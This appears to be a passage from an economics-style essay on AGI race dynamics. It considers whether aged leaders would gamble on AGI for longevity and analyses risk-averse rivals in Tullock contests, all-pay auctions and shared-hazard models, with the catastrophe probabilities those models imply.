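Some old people may feel that they have lived long enough. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A 72-year-old who held this view would have no reason to risk anything for extra centuries of life, but would also have little of their own to lose. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful AI could remove.

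In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health, and over two thirds would trade no more than a month. Those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This suggests that people with few years left don't value a year of life any less. But the study didn't offer patients a gamble, and someone who wouldn't give up a month for better health might still risk that month for a chance of several more decades.

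### Are older leaders more reckless?

In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them.

This seems to support the argument, but Horowitz and colleagues also found that the pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one person. Those are the regimes where an old leader could most easily risk everyone's life for private reasons. The general pattern might also have other causes. For example, a country that expects trouble may prefer an experienced leader, who will usually be older.

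Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, addressed this problem by studying close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck plays a large part in who wins a very close election, so countries where the older candidate narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where the younger one did. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict after the older candidate won. This is better evidence about the effect of age itself, but it covers only democracies.

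Neither study tests the argument about AI directly, because winning a war has never given a leader a much longer life. But together they give us reason to doubt the simpler idea that old leaders are generally reckless because they have less to lose.

### What leaders say about living longer

On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about longevity as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025), Putin's interpreter said that repeated organ transplants could let people grow younger and even become immortal. Troianovski and Buckley's *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* reports that Xi suggested people might soon live to 150.

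The exchange shows that two powerful old men had at least thought about living much longer, but not what they would risk for it. Troianovski and Buckley describe it as small talk, and the microphone caught only fragments. Transplants are unlikely to work as Putin described. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body. Surgeons also cannot yet replace a brain.

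A leader who really believed in transplants would have less reason to gamble on AGI. If they expected ordinary medicine to raise their remaining years from 12 to 30, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 73% to 52%. The leader with the strongest motive to gamble is one who badly wants a longer life and thinks only AGI can provide it in time.

### What AI company heads say

The people who run the leading AI companies are mostly much younger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are all around 40, so they probably have about 40 years left. If they cared only about their own life expectancy, their cutoffs would be close to those of the average person in Bostrom's model.

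A younger person can still have personal reasons to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes, "I feel the urgency personally". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet he argues in the same essay that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

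In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends mostly on how carefully people build AI. This is a fair criticism of any single cutoff, though it fits models in which the risk falls over time. He still opposes stopping or pausing development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

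On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, is sceptical, noting that Altman is hardly powerless to slow things down.

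We can't infer motives from these statements. We would expect someone who cares about humanity to call for delay, but a selfish person could do so too. In the example above, someone with 40 years left who cared only about their own life would want to wait 11 years. The head of a company might also support limits because they would bind competitors, or to please regulators and employees. And to infer how much risk a person would accept from their support for a delay, we would need to know how large they think the risk is and how much they expect the delay to reduce it.

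Actions that require a sacrifice are somewhat better evidence. Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay suggests that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, but the company could also gain from a better reputation or from avoiding an accident.

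A six-week delay also reveals little about how someone weighs their own lifespan, because even an old person is very unlikely to die during it. A leader with 12 expected years left has about a 1% chance of dying in six weeks, compared with 15% in a two-year slowdown and 57% in a ten-year one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, the agreement would need the support of leaders who might not expect to live until the launch.

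## How risk-averse rivals compete when effort costs money

A company or country that joins the AGI race must decide how much to spend on it. What another dollar achieves depends on how much everyone else spends, so a risk cutoff doesn't determine the amount. Economists study such decisions as contests, in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. In the standard version, effort costs money but doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

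### The standard contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the usual model in 1980 to study how companies lobby for government favours. Each of n rivals starts with wealth w and chooses an amount x to spend. One of them wins the whole prize V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Nobody gets their money back, so a rival ends up with w − x + V if it wins and w − x if it loses.

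In equilibrium, no rival can do better by changing its own spending. When n identical rivals each spend x, an extra dollar from one of them raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). Risk-neutral rivals, whose utility is linear in money, stop spending when this extra chance is worth a dollar, so each spends (n − 1)V/n². If the prize V is $1,000 billion, two rivals spend $250 billion each and ten spend $90 billion each. As the number of rivals grows, their total spending approaches the value of the prize.

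As a group, the rivals gain nothing from this spending. If all ten spent a dollar instead of $90 billion, each would still have a 10% chance of winning.

### Why risk aversion can raise or lower spending

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, found that risk-averse rivals may spend either more or less than risk-neutral ones. Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, explains this with two opposing effects. Spending is a gamble that reduces the money a rival is sure to keep, which gives a risk-averse rival a reason to spend less. But spending more also makes losing less likely, which a risk-averse rival values as a form of protection.

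Which effect is stronger depends partly on the chance of winning. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p)V², where p is the chance of winning and V is the value of the prize. Raising p from 10% to 20% increases the variance from 0.09V² to 0.16V², while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces the variance by the same amount. Near 50%, a small change in p has almost no effect on the variance.

Sahm gives an example in which risk aversion makes no difference. A risk-neutral player competes with a player who has quadratic utility and therefore cares only about the mean and variance of the outcome. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value and has an even chance of winning, as two risk-neutral players would.

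Risk aversion has a clearer effect on money spent to make the prize larger. Such spending widens the gap between winning and losing without making a win more likely, and Konrad and Schlesinger found that risk aversion always reduces it. A risk-averse lab would therefore spend less on making a future AGI more profitable, but might spend more on reaching AGI first.

### Why prudence matters

Treich (2010) found a condition that removes the ambiguity. If identical rivals are prudent as well as risk averse, they spend less than risk-neutral ones. His proof starts from the equilibrium condition, which Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, also use. When each rival's chance equals its share of spending, the condition is

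(n − 1)/(n²x) × [u(w + V − x) − u(w − x)] = (1/n) × u′(w + V − x) + (1 − 1/n) × u′(w − x).

The left side is the benefit of spending another dollar, which is the extra chance of winning times the difference in utility between winning and losing. The right side is the expected cost. A dollar is worth u′(w + V − x) to a winner and u′(w − x) to a loser, who values it more because they are poorer.

With two rivals, the cost of spending more is the average of marginal utility at the two outcomes, winning and losing. The benefit depends on the average of marginal utility over all wealth levels between them. If marginal utility falls in a straight line, as with quadratic utility, the two averages are equal and the rivals spend as much as risk-neutral ones. For prudent rivals, whose marginal utility falls more slowly as wealth rises, the average over the range is lower than the average of its two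 ends, so they spend less.

For example, suppose two rivals have CRRA utility with γ = 2, start with $650 billion each, and compete for a prize of $1,000 billion. In equilibrium each spends $150 billion, which leaves the loser with $500 billion and the winner with $1,500 billion. Average marginal utility over that range is 60% of the average at its two ends, so each rival spends 60% of the $250 billion that a risk-neutral rival would.

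With two rivals, risk aversion reduces spending if and only if they are prudent. If their marginal utility fell at an accelerating rate, they would spend more than risk-neutral rivals. With more than two rivals, each is more likely to lose than to win, so the loser's high marginal utility gets more weight, and risk aversion can reduce spending even without prudence.

*Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) extends Treich's result to rivals who differ from one another, as long as none has more than a 50% chance of winning. A race with a clear favourite might therefore be an exception, because a risk-averse favourite may spend extra to protect its lead.

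The timing of the spending also matters. The standard model treats the spending and the award of the prize as simultaneous, but a lab pays for research years before it knows whether it has won. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, separates the two. A rival spends x from its present wealth w₀, and later has wealth w₁ plus the prize if it wins. It stops spending when

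u′(w₀ − x) = D × (extra chance of winning per dollar) × [u(w₁ + V) − u(w₁)],

where D is the discount factor for utility in the later period. Risk aversion now reduces spending without any need for prudence, provided that the contestants' wealth satisfies a constraint. It is enough, for example, that a rival is no richer just after paying than it will be later if it loses. A dollar then costs at least as much utility as it would cost a future loser, while concave utility makes the prize worth less than V such dollars. This seems a better description of an AGI race than the one-period model. It also implies that rivals who expect AGI to take longer will spend less, because they discount the prize more heavily.

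### How much many rivals spend

Cornes and Hartley also work out what happens when a large number of identical rivals compete. Let X = nx be their total spending. An extra dollar from one rival raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/(nX), which approaches 1/X as n grows. Each rival's own spending becomes tiny, and so does its chance of winning. The cost of another dollar is therefore close to its marginal utility at present wealth. If we measure money from that starting point, the equilibrium condition becomes

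(1/X) × [u(V) − u(0)] = u′(0),

so total spending tends to

X = [u(V) − u(0)] / u′(0).

With linear utility, the rivals together spend V, the full value of the prize, and with concave utility they always spend less. If utility has a ceiling, total spending does too, however large the prize becomes.

*Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) shows that total spending tends to (1 − exp(−αV))/α as the number of rivals grows, where V is the prize and α is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. This limit never exceeds 1/α, however large the prize. With α = 0.1 per billion dollars and a prize of $1,000 billion, total spending tends to $10 billion, compared with $1,000 billion under risk neutrality. A prize of only $50 billion would attract almost as much, about $9.9 billion.

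The table shows total spending for several values of α when the prize is $1,000 billion. The second column gives the guaranteed sum that a contestant with that α would value as much as a free 50% chance of winning the prize.

| α per billion dollars | Certain sum as good as an even chance | Total spending, two rivals | Total spending, many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | $500 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
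| 0.001 | $380 billion | $462 billion | $632 billion |
| 0.01 | $69 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.1 | $6.9 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

When the prize is far above 1/α, the number of rivals hardly affects their total spending. With α = 0.1, two rivals would spend $5 billion each and a thousand would spend $10 million each, or $10 billion in total either way.

The second column suggests that α = 0.1 is too high for a large company or a state, since few would give up an even chance of a trillion dollars for $7 billion. We can also use the model to infer an upper limit on α from spending. If CARA rivals together spend $100 billion of their own money, each participant must have an α below 0.01, because anyone more risk averse would have dropped out.

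With CRRA utility, total spending also depends on how rich the rivals already are. If rivals with $100 billion each compete for $1,000 billion, their total spending approaches $240 billion with logarithmic utility, or $91 billion with γ = 2, as the number of rivals grows. Raising the prize tenfold increases these totals to $462 billion and $99 billion. When γ exceeds 1, total spending can never exceed w/(γ − 1), where w is each rival's wealth, so with γ = 2 the limit is the wealth of one rival. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, but the prize must still become many times larger to attract much more spending.

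### How the least risk-averse drive out the rest

When rivals differ in their attitudes to risk, the same formula determines who drops out. A rival spends nothing once total spending reaches its own value of [u(V) − u(0)]/u′(0), because spending even one dollar would then reduce its expected utility. This threshold is $10 billion for a rival with α = 0.1 and almost $100 billion for one with α = 0.01. Two rivals with α = 0.01 spend about $100 billion between them, so rivals with α = 0.1 would stay out, however many there were.

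Cornes and Hartley conclude that total spending in a large contest depends on the least risk-averse people in the pool of possible entrants, not on the average. If there are enough of these people, everyone else leaves. If the pool keeps supplying people who are closer and closer to risk neutral, rivals could together spend the whole value of the prize, although all of them are risk averse.

For AGI, this means that most potential developers could be cautious about money without reducing total spending much. Those who stay in the race would be the ones least bothered by the chance of losing money. They need not be unusually bold, since under CRRA utility a richer contestant is less averse to risking a given sum. In the earlier example with γ = 2, two rivals with $650 billion each spend $300 billion in total. A third with the same γ but only $100 billion would stay out because it is poorer,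 as it would drop out once total spending reached $91 billion.

Even identical rivals may not all take part. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten contestants who share the same quadratic utility function. In one equilibrium, each spends 5.6% of the prize. In another, three spend 18.4% each and the other seven spend nothing. The seven stay out because each would enter only if the total spent were below 55% of the prize, and the three together spend 55.2%.

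The selection effect depends on what a small budget can achieve. In some versions of the contest, a rival's chance of winning rises at an unlimited rate as its spending increases from zero, so every rival spends at least a little and the more cautious ones hold down total spending. This assumption seems unrealistic for AGI, because a lab with a very small budget has almost no chance of developing it first.

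A willingness to take risks can also make up for lower ability. In March and Sahm's *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, two players with CARA utility compete, and the abler one gets more lottery tickets per dollar. If the abler player's α exceeds its rival's by a larger factor than its ability does, the less able player becomes the favourite once the prize is large enough. Suppose one lab gets twice as much from each dollar as its rival, but its α is 0.01 per billion dollars and its rival's is 0.0025. The abler lab is more likely to win a small prize, but its rival is the favourite for any prize above about $420 billion.

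### When only the winner pays

In the contests discussed so far, both winners and losers pay for their effort. Liu and colleagues find the opposite effect in contests where only the winner pays. Risk-averse rivals choose more effort than risk-neutral ones, and their effort increases with their risk aversion. This result does not depend on prudence.

Their main example is a young professional golfer with a sponsor. The sponsor pays the golfer's expenses in return for a share of any winnings, so the golfer loses nothing by competing and failing. If c is what the winner must pay and c′ is how much that rises with each extra unit of effort, the equilibrium condition is

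(extra chance of winning) × [u(w + V − c) − u(w)] = (1/n) × u′(w + V − c) × c′.

The cost on the right now arises only when the contestant has won and is rich, which is when a dollar matters least. Because utility is concave, the utility gained from winning exceeds the dollar gain multiplied by the winner's low marginal utility. Risk-averse contestants are therefore willing to give up much of the prize for a better chance of winning the rest.

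Funding from investors can enormously change how much labs spend. Suppose two labs compete for $1,000 billion, and investors give each lab x in return for 2x if it wins, so they break even on average when each lab has an even chance. Risk-neutral founders would raise $167 billion each. Founders with α = 0.1 would raise about $474 billion each and keep only $53 billion if they won, because that already brings them very close to their utility ceiling. If the same founders had to pay in advance from their own wealth, they would spend $5 billion each.

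Investor-funded laboratories resemble this case when the founders decide how much to raise, lose little of their own money if they fail, and give up a larger share of the winnings as they raise more. The resemblance is probably closest for a young company with few assets, because the founders of a valuable company have something to lose. The more shares they sell, the less they have left if the company loses the race but survives as a smaller business. Large companies that pay for data centres from their own profits, and governments that pay from taxes, are closer to the standard contest.

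If investors control the budget, their attitude to risk matters instead of the founders'. Liu and colleagues note that an investor who sponsors every contestant bears no risk, since one of them is sure to win. Such an investor would also have little reason to fund an expensive race, because extra spending would mostly move the prize from one of its companies to another.

Liu and colleagues find the same reversal in two other arrangements. In one, a venture capital firm or government agency gives every contestant seed money from a fixed budget and then awards the rest to the winner, who in effect pays everyone's costs. In the other, companies bid for a construction contract by promising extra features, which only the winner has to build.

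### When the biggest spender always wins

In the standard contest, the rival that spends the most can still lose. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and everyone pays their bid. In *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006) study such auctions when each player knows how much the prize is worth to them but not how much it is worth to the others.

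They prove that risk-averse players who value the prize very little bid less than they would if they were risk neutral, while those who value it very highly bid more. The low bidders will probably lose and don't want to waste their money, whereas the high bidders are likely to win and would hate to miss out.

In one example, two players have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and utility U(x) = x − εx², where a larger ε means more risk aversion. To a close approximation, a player with value v bids

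v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3).

Risk-averse players with values below 2/3 bid less than risk-neutral players, and those with values above 2/3 bid more. With ε = 0.25, a player with a value of 1 bids 0.54 instead of 0.5, and average total spending rises by about 2.5%. But spending can also fall, as Fibich and colleagues show with an example in which most players have values close to the maximum.

The usual advantage of less risk-averse players reverses in a different all-pay auction, where each player knows how much the others value the prize. According to *Heterogeneous Risk/Loss Aversion in Complete Information All-pay Auctions* (2017), the more risk-averse players either drop out or bid higher than the others and win more often.

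An AGI race probably falls somewhere between these models. Money matters a great deal, but a rival with a better idea might beat one with more computers. The closer the race is to an auction, the less we can rely on risk aversion to restrain the contestants who most want to win.

### What people do in experiments

Cornes and Hartley report that an early laboratory test of two-player contests, by Millner and Pratt (1991), gave results consistent with lower spending under risk aversion. Sahm reports that most later experiments also found that more risk-averse people spend less. He suggests that prudence may be the real cause, since more risk-averse people also tend to be more prudent.

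March and Sahm ran a larger experiment with 192 participants at the Technical University of Munich. They first measured risk aversion with ten choices between a certain 180 points and a chance of winning 400 points that rose from 10% to 100%. A risk-neutral person would take the safe option four times. Participants with consistent choices took it about five times on average.

The participants then played 30 contests each, making 5,760 decisions in total. In every contest they had 600 points to spend and met a randomly chosen opponent. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 contests and 1,000 points in the last ten. Before deciding, they saw how many safe choices their opponent had made. Both players were equally able in half of the sessions, while in the other half one player's points bought twice as many lottery tickets as the other's.

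Players with equal abilities and some experience spent an average of 58 points on the small prize and 255 on the large one. Risk-neutral players would spend 50 and 250. Someone with CARA utility who made five safe choices would spend about 50 on the small prize and between 150 and 230 on the large one. People therefore spent more than the theory predicts, even though most were risk averse.

The theory did better at predicting differences between players. Among players who were more risk averse than their opponents, those with greater risk aversion spent less. When two players were equally able and differed by one or two safe choices, raising the prize to 1,000 points increased the less risk-averse player's chance of winning by 8 to 10 percentage points. Among players who were both abler and less risk averse than their opponents, the more risk-averse ones won more often when the prize was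 small. This fits the idea that risk-averse favourites protect their lead, although March and Sahm attribute it mainly to the favourites' opponents spending less.

Ability mattered more than attitudes to risk. With the small prize, the less risk-averse player's chance of winning was 24 percentage points higher than in an equal contest if they were the more able player, and 21 points lower if they were the less able. Even with the large prize, being less risk-averse never made the less able player the favourite.

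However, that prize was worth only €10, and the predicted advantage of being less risk-averse grows with the stakes. The players also used money the experimenters had given them. People might be much more careful with their own savings, or much less careful with an investor's billions.

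## How risk-averse rivals compete when effort raises a shared risk

Founders who race with investors' money lose little of their own if they fail, but they die like everyone else if an AI causes a catastrophe. If effort costs no money and its only drawback is extra danger, risk aversion has a simpler effect than in contests where rivals pay for effort out of their own wealth.

### A contest with a shared hazard

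The following model is only an illustration, simple enough to solve by hand. Each of N rivals chooses an effort xᵢ, and their efforts add up to X. Effort means anything that increases speed but reduces safety, such as skipping tests. Each unit of effort adds k to the total hazard, so everyone survives with probability exp(−kX). If there is no catastrophe, rival i wins with probability xᵢ/X.

Catastrophe has a utility of zero, losing has a utility of L and winning has a utility of W, so the prize ratio is R = (W − L)/L. Rival i's expected utility is

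exp(−kX) × [L + (W − L) × xᵢ/X] = L × exp(−kX) × (1 + R × xᵢ/X).

If rival i makes slightly more effort, the chance of survival falls at the proportional rate k, while its expected utility given survival rises at the proportional rate

R(X − xᵢ) / [X(X + Rxᵢ)].

This second rate falls as xᵢ grows, so each rival has a single best level of effort, where the two rates are equal. When all rivals are identical, each makes 1/N of the total effort. Substituting xᵢ = X/N and multiplying by X gives the equilibrium hazard:

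kX = (N − 1)R/(N + R).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published model. Each lab's payoff is also a shared chance of survival multiplied by the value of a prize it may win, but the labs compete through their arrival dates and discount the future. The expression (N − 1)R/(N + R) determines how much the contest adds to their incentive to hurry. The same expression, divided by N, appears in Polborn's condition for how far each developer will loosen its safety restrictions.

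The table shows the risk of catastrophe with two rivals when the loser keeps consuming as much as today. We use the same utility functions as for the risk cutoffs, so losing has a utility of 1 in the linear column and 6 in the others.

| Winning multiplies consumption by | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 56% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 31% | 7.4% |
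| any amount, in the limit | 63% | 63% | 7.4% |

With linear utility, a thousandfold prize makes R about 1,000 and the risk 63%. With logarithmic utility and a 55-fold prize, R is 0.67 and the risk is 22%. With bounded utility, losing has a utility of 6 and winning at most 7, so R is at most 1/6 and the risk at most 7.4%.

All of this risk is wasteful. If both rivals made the same tiny effort, each would still have an even chance of winning and there would be almost no danger. But either could then make its victory almost certain by trying slightly harder.

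The prize can also be a longer life. For the leader with 12 expected years left, the rest of life was worth 8.8 discounted years without a cure for ageing and 32.6 with one. If two such leaders compete and only the winner gets the cure, R is 2.7 and the risk is 44%. If each had 40 expected years left, R would be 0.79 and the risk 25%. But if the winner's AI would extend the loser's life too, R could be close to zero.

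The equilibrium risk does not depend on k. If engineers halved the danger of each unit of effort, the rivals would double their effort and the total risk would stay the same. Polborn gives a numerical example with the same property. This result is probably too pessimistic, because real labs cannot double their speed whenever they like. When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's simulations, labs lose only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain by racing faster.

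### Why more concave utility always lowers the risk

In this model, more concave utility always reduces the risk, whether or not the rivals are prudent. To make a utility function more concave without moving catastrophe from zero, apply to it an increasing, strictly concave function f with f(0) = 0. Since f rises more and more slowly from zero, the ratio f(z)/z falls as z increases. Winning has a higher utility than losing, so

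f(W)/W < f(L)/L, and therefore f(W)/f(L) < W/L.

The prize ratio R is W/L − 1, so more concave utility lowers it. The hazard, (N − 1)R/(N + R), always rises with R, so more concave utility lowers the hazard too.

R is the highest risk of death, expressed as odds, that a person would accept to turn a certain loss into a certain win. For someone with R = 1/6, that risk is one in seven. A more risk-averse person accepts a smaller risk, and so has a smaller R.

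Prudence matters in contests where rivals spend money to compete, because the utility they lose by spending depends on their marginal utility of money. Here, effort changes only the probabilities of three fixed outcomes, so only the two gaps in utility between them matter.

Contests for money have exceptions, such as favourites who protect their lead and founders who spend investors' money. These exceptions also disappear when effort raises a shared risk, because a favourite who tries harder makes the worst outcome more likely, and investors cannot bear the founders' risk of dying.

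These results change if effort costs money as well as raising the shared risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models both effects. Each player has a chance of winning a prize, bears a share of the cost of any disaster and pays for its own safety and performance. The players are risk neutral about money. If they were not, prudence could matter again.

The proof does not establish how much the risk falls. For a thousandfold prize, replacing linear utility with its square root reduces R from 999 to about 31, but with two rivals the risk falls only from 63% to 61%. Curvature reduces the risk substantially only when it makes winning not much better than losing.

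Risk aversion can make a larger difference in Gan's model, which starts with a prize ratio, R, of 3. At that ratio, three labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the speed that was best for all three, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%. A lab that survives without the prize is worth a quarter as much as one that wins it. With square-root utility, winning would therefore be only twice as good as losing, and R would fall to 1. Gan reports a 49% probability of catastrophe at that ratio.

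These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and sets how decisive an early arrival is so that racing labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Even with no contest, the probability in Gan's model is 12%, twice what it is under the common rule, because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

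### What more rivals do

Adding rivals always raises the risk in the shared-hazard contest, but bounded utility limits how far it can go.

| Number of rivals | R = 1/6 | R = 0.67 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 22% | 63% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| 10 | 14% | 43% | above 99.9% |
| very many, in the limit | 15% | 49% | almost 100% |

As N grows, the total hazard approaches R, which is the utility gained by winning divided by the utility of surviving as a loser. In a contest for money, total spending approaches a similar ratio, but the divisor is the utility of one more dollar.

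With enough rivals, the race becomes worse for each of them than having no AGI. If life without AGI is as good as life after losing, the race multiplies each rival's expected utility by exp(−kX) × (1 + R/N). With two rivals, this factor is always above 1, though only by 0.3% when R is 1/6. With three rivals and the same R, it is 0.95. When R is 1,000, the race is worse than no AGI once there are seven rivals. They race anyway, because no rival can stop the others by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar turning point in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

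Polborn's own model gives the opposite result. If R is at most 1, the danger is greatest with two rivals, and adding more makes everyone somewhat more careful. The results differ because only the least restrained developer can trigger the catastrophe in Polborn's model, so a new rival adds no danger by matching the others. Each extra rival also makes a small gain in strength less likely to decide who wins.

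Gan finds that when one of N rivals slows down, the others slow down a little too if R exceeds N(N − 2) and speed up if R is smaller. The shared-hazard contest gives the same condition. A single opponent therefore always slows down in response, but two opponents do so only if R is above 3. If R is lower, two cautious rivals would partly cancel out the restraint of the third. When one of three labs slows down a lot, Gan finds that the others reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three slowed as much.

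### Bold and cautious rivals

Real contestants will value the prize differently. If rival i has its own prize ratio Rᵢ, the same equilibrium condition gives its share of the total effort as

xᵢ/X = (1 − kX/Rᵢ) / (1 + kX).

The shares of all the active rivals must add up to 1, so

kX = (N − 1) / (1 + Σ1/Rᵢ),

where N and the sum include only active rivals. A rival is active only if kX is below its own Rᵢ. Otherwise, even a small effort would add more danger than it was worth.

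| Rivals | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two cautious (R = 1/6 each) | 7.4% |
| One bold (R = 10), one cautious (R = 1/6) | 13% |
| Two bold (R = 10 each) | 57% |
| Two bold, one cautious | 57% |

When one rival is bold and the other cautious, the bold one makes 86% of the effort and wins 86% of the time if both survive. But it needs only enough effort to beat a cautious rival, so the total risk stays fairly low, and would be just over 13% even if the bold rival's R were infinite. The hazard is below the prize ratio of every active rival, and at least two rivals must be active, so the hazard can never exceed the second-highest prize ratio in the race. A second bold rival therefore adds far more risk than the first.

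With two bold rivals, the hazard is 0.83, well above 1/6, so a cautious third rival drops out. In contests where rivals spend money, the least risk-averse also drive out the rest, but those who leave keep their money and are safe. In this race, the cautious rival gives up its chance of winning and still faces a 57% risk of death.

In Polborn's model, one reckless developer raises the risk to the level it would reach if all developers were equally reckless. All developers choose the same level of restraint in equilibrium, because a cautious developer that is more restrained than its rivals can catch up without adding to the risk. Only the most reckless developer's prize ratio determines how strict that shared restraint can be. In Polborn's numerical example, with a moderately decisive contest, two developers with R = 1/6 create a risk of 3.7% in the safest equilibrium. If one of them has R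 = 10, the risk is 29%, the same as if both did.

Polborn's model is more realistic if catastrophe happens once anyone's AI crosses some threshold, while the shared-hazard contest is more realistic if every lab's system could escape or fail independently.

In both models, a more decisive contest weakens the effect of caution. If a rival's chance of winning depends on the square of its effort, the hazard doubles, so the risk with two cautious rivals rises from 7.4% to 14%. Polborn proves that if the stronger technology is likely enough to win, all developers abandon restraint, even if each values the prize very little compared with survival.

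The rivals in these models choose their effort once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, with the danger depending only on the firm in the lead. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they go no further than the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing slightly ahead. In one example, the total risk reaches 78%, compared with 22% if the firms' market shares were fixed. Concave utility would make them stop earlier, because the same rise in profit would increase utility by a smaller proportion. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

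### When losing is almost as bad as catastrophe

The calculations that give low risks for bounded utility assume that losers go on living as they do today. If losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe, L is close to zero and R is very large, however curved the utility function is. Two rivals then face a risk close to 63%, even if neither cares much about becoming richer than they are today.

This matters even if the loser is not close to death. The next table shows the risk with two rivals when the winner's consumption rises 55-fold and the loser's falls.

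| Loser's consumption compared with today | Logarithmic | Bounded (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 22% | 7.3% |
| Half | 26% | 15% |
| A quarter | 31% | 33% |
| A sixth | 33% | 53% |

If losing reduces consumption to a quarter of today's level or less, the rivals with bounded utility take the greater risk. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that utility becomes more concave over all three outcomes, including death. Jones's functions keep the value of life today fixed at 6, so raising γ from 1 to 2 makes great wealth less attractive but also brings the utility of poverty much closer to that of death. People with bounded utility might therefore risk their lives to avoid being ruined by a rival, even if they would accept little risk to get rich.

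Tan assigns the loser a payoff of about zero, so R is very high if catastrophe is also worth about zero. Tan reaches a stronger conclusion in a timing game, where the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on either side's decision.

Other authors think losing to a rival is far better than catastrophe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W here measures the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs C. If we count that outcome as −C, the prize ratio is

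R = W/(1 − W + C).

When the winner takes everything (W = 1), R is infinite if C is zero, 1 if C is 1, and 1/6 if C is 6. A contestant can therefore be cautious even in a winner-takes-all race if catastrophe would be much worse than defeat.

Roussel and colleagues find that if both states consider catastrophe bad enough, both choose to pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, either mutual pausing or mutual racing can be stable, and the outcome depends on trust between them. If the states are nearly tied in the race and fear each other more than catastrophe, both race.

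A complete pause is never stable in the shared-hazard contest, because when no one else makes any effort, a rival can win the whole prize with a tiny effort and almost no risk. But in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races must accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is enough to deter a cautious one. Caution may therefore be more effective when getting ahead requires one large and obviously dangerous step than when it requires many small ones.

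### When ability matters too

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, winning depends on capability as well as on skimping on safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

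The teams' enmity, e, equals R/(1 + R), so it is the highest risk of disaster a team would accept to turn a certain loss into a certain win. For example, a team with R = 1/6 has an enmity of 1/7.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, n teams create a risk of

1 − μ/(en)

when μ is below en, and no risk otherwise. With two teams and an enmity of 1/7, the risk disappears once μ reaches 2/7. Caution can therefore make this race completely safe, which never happens in the shared-hazard contest. But if μ is close to zero, so that ability hardly matters, even slight enmity makes both teams abandon almost all safety.

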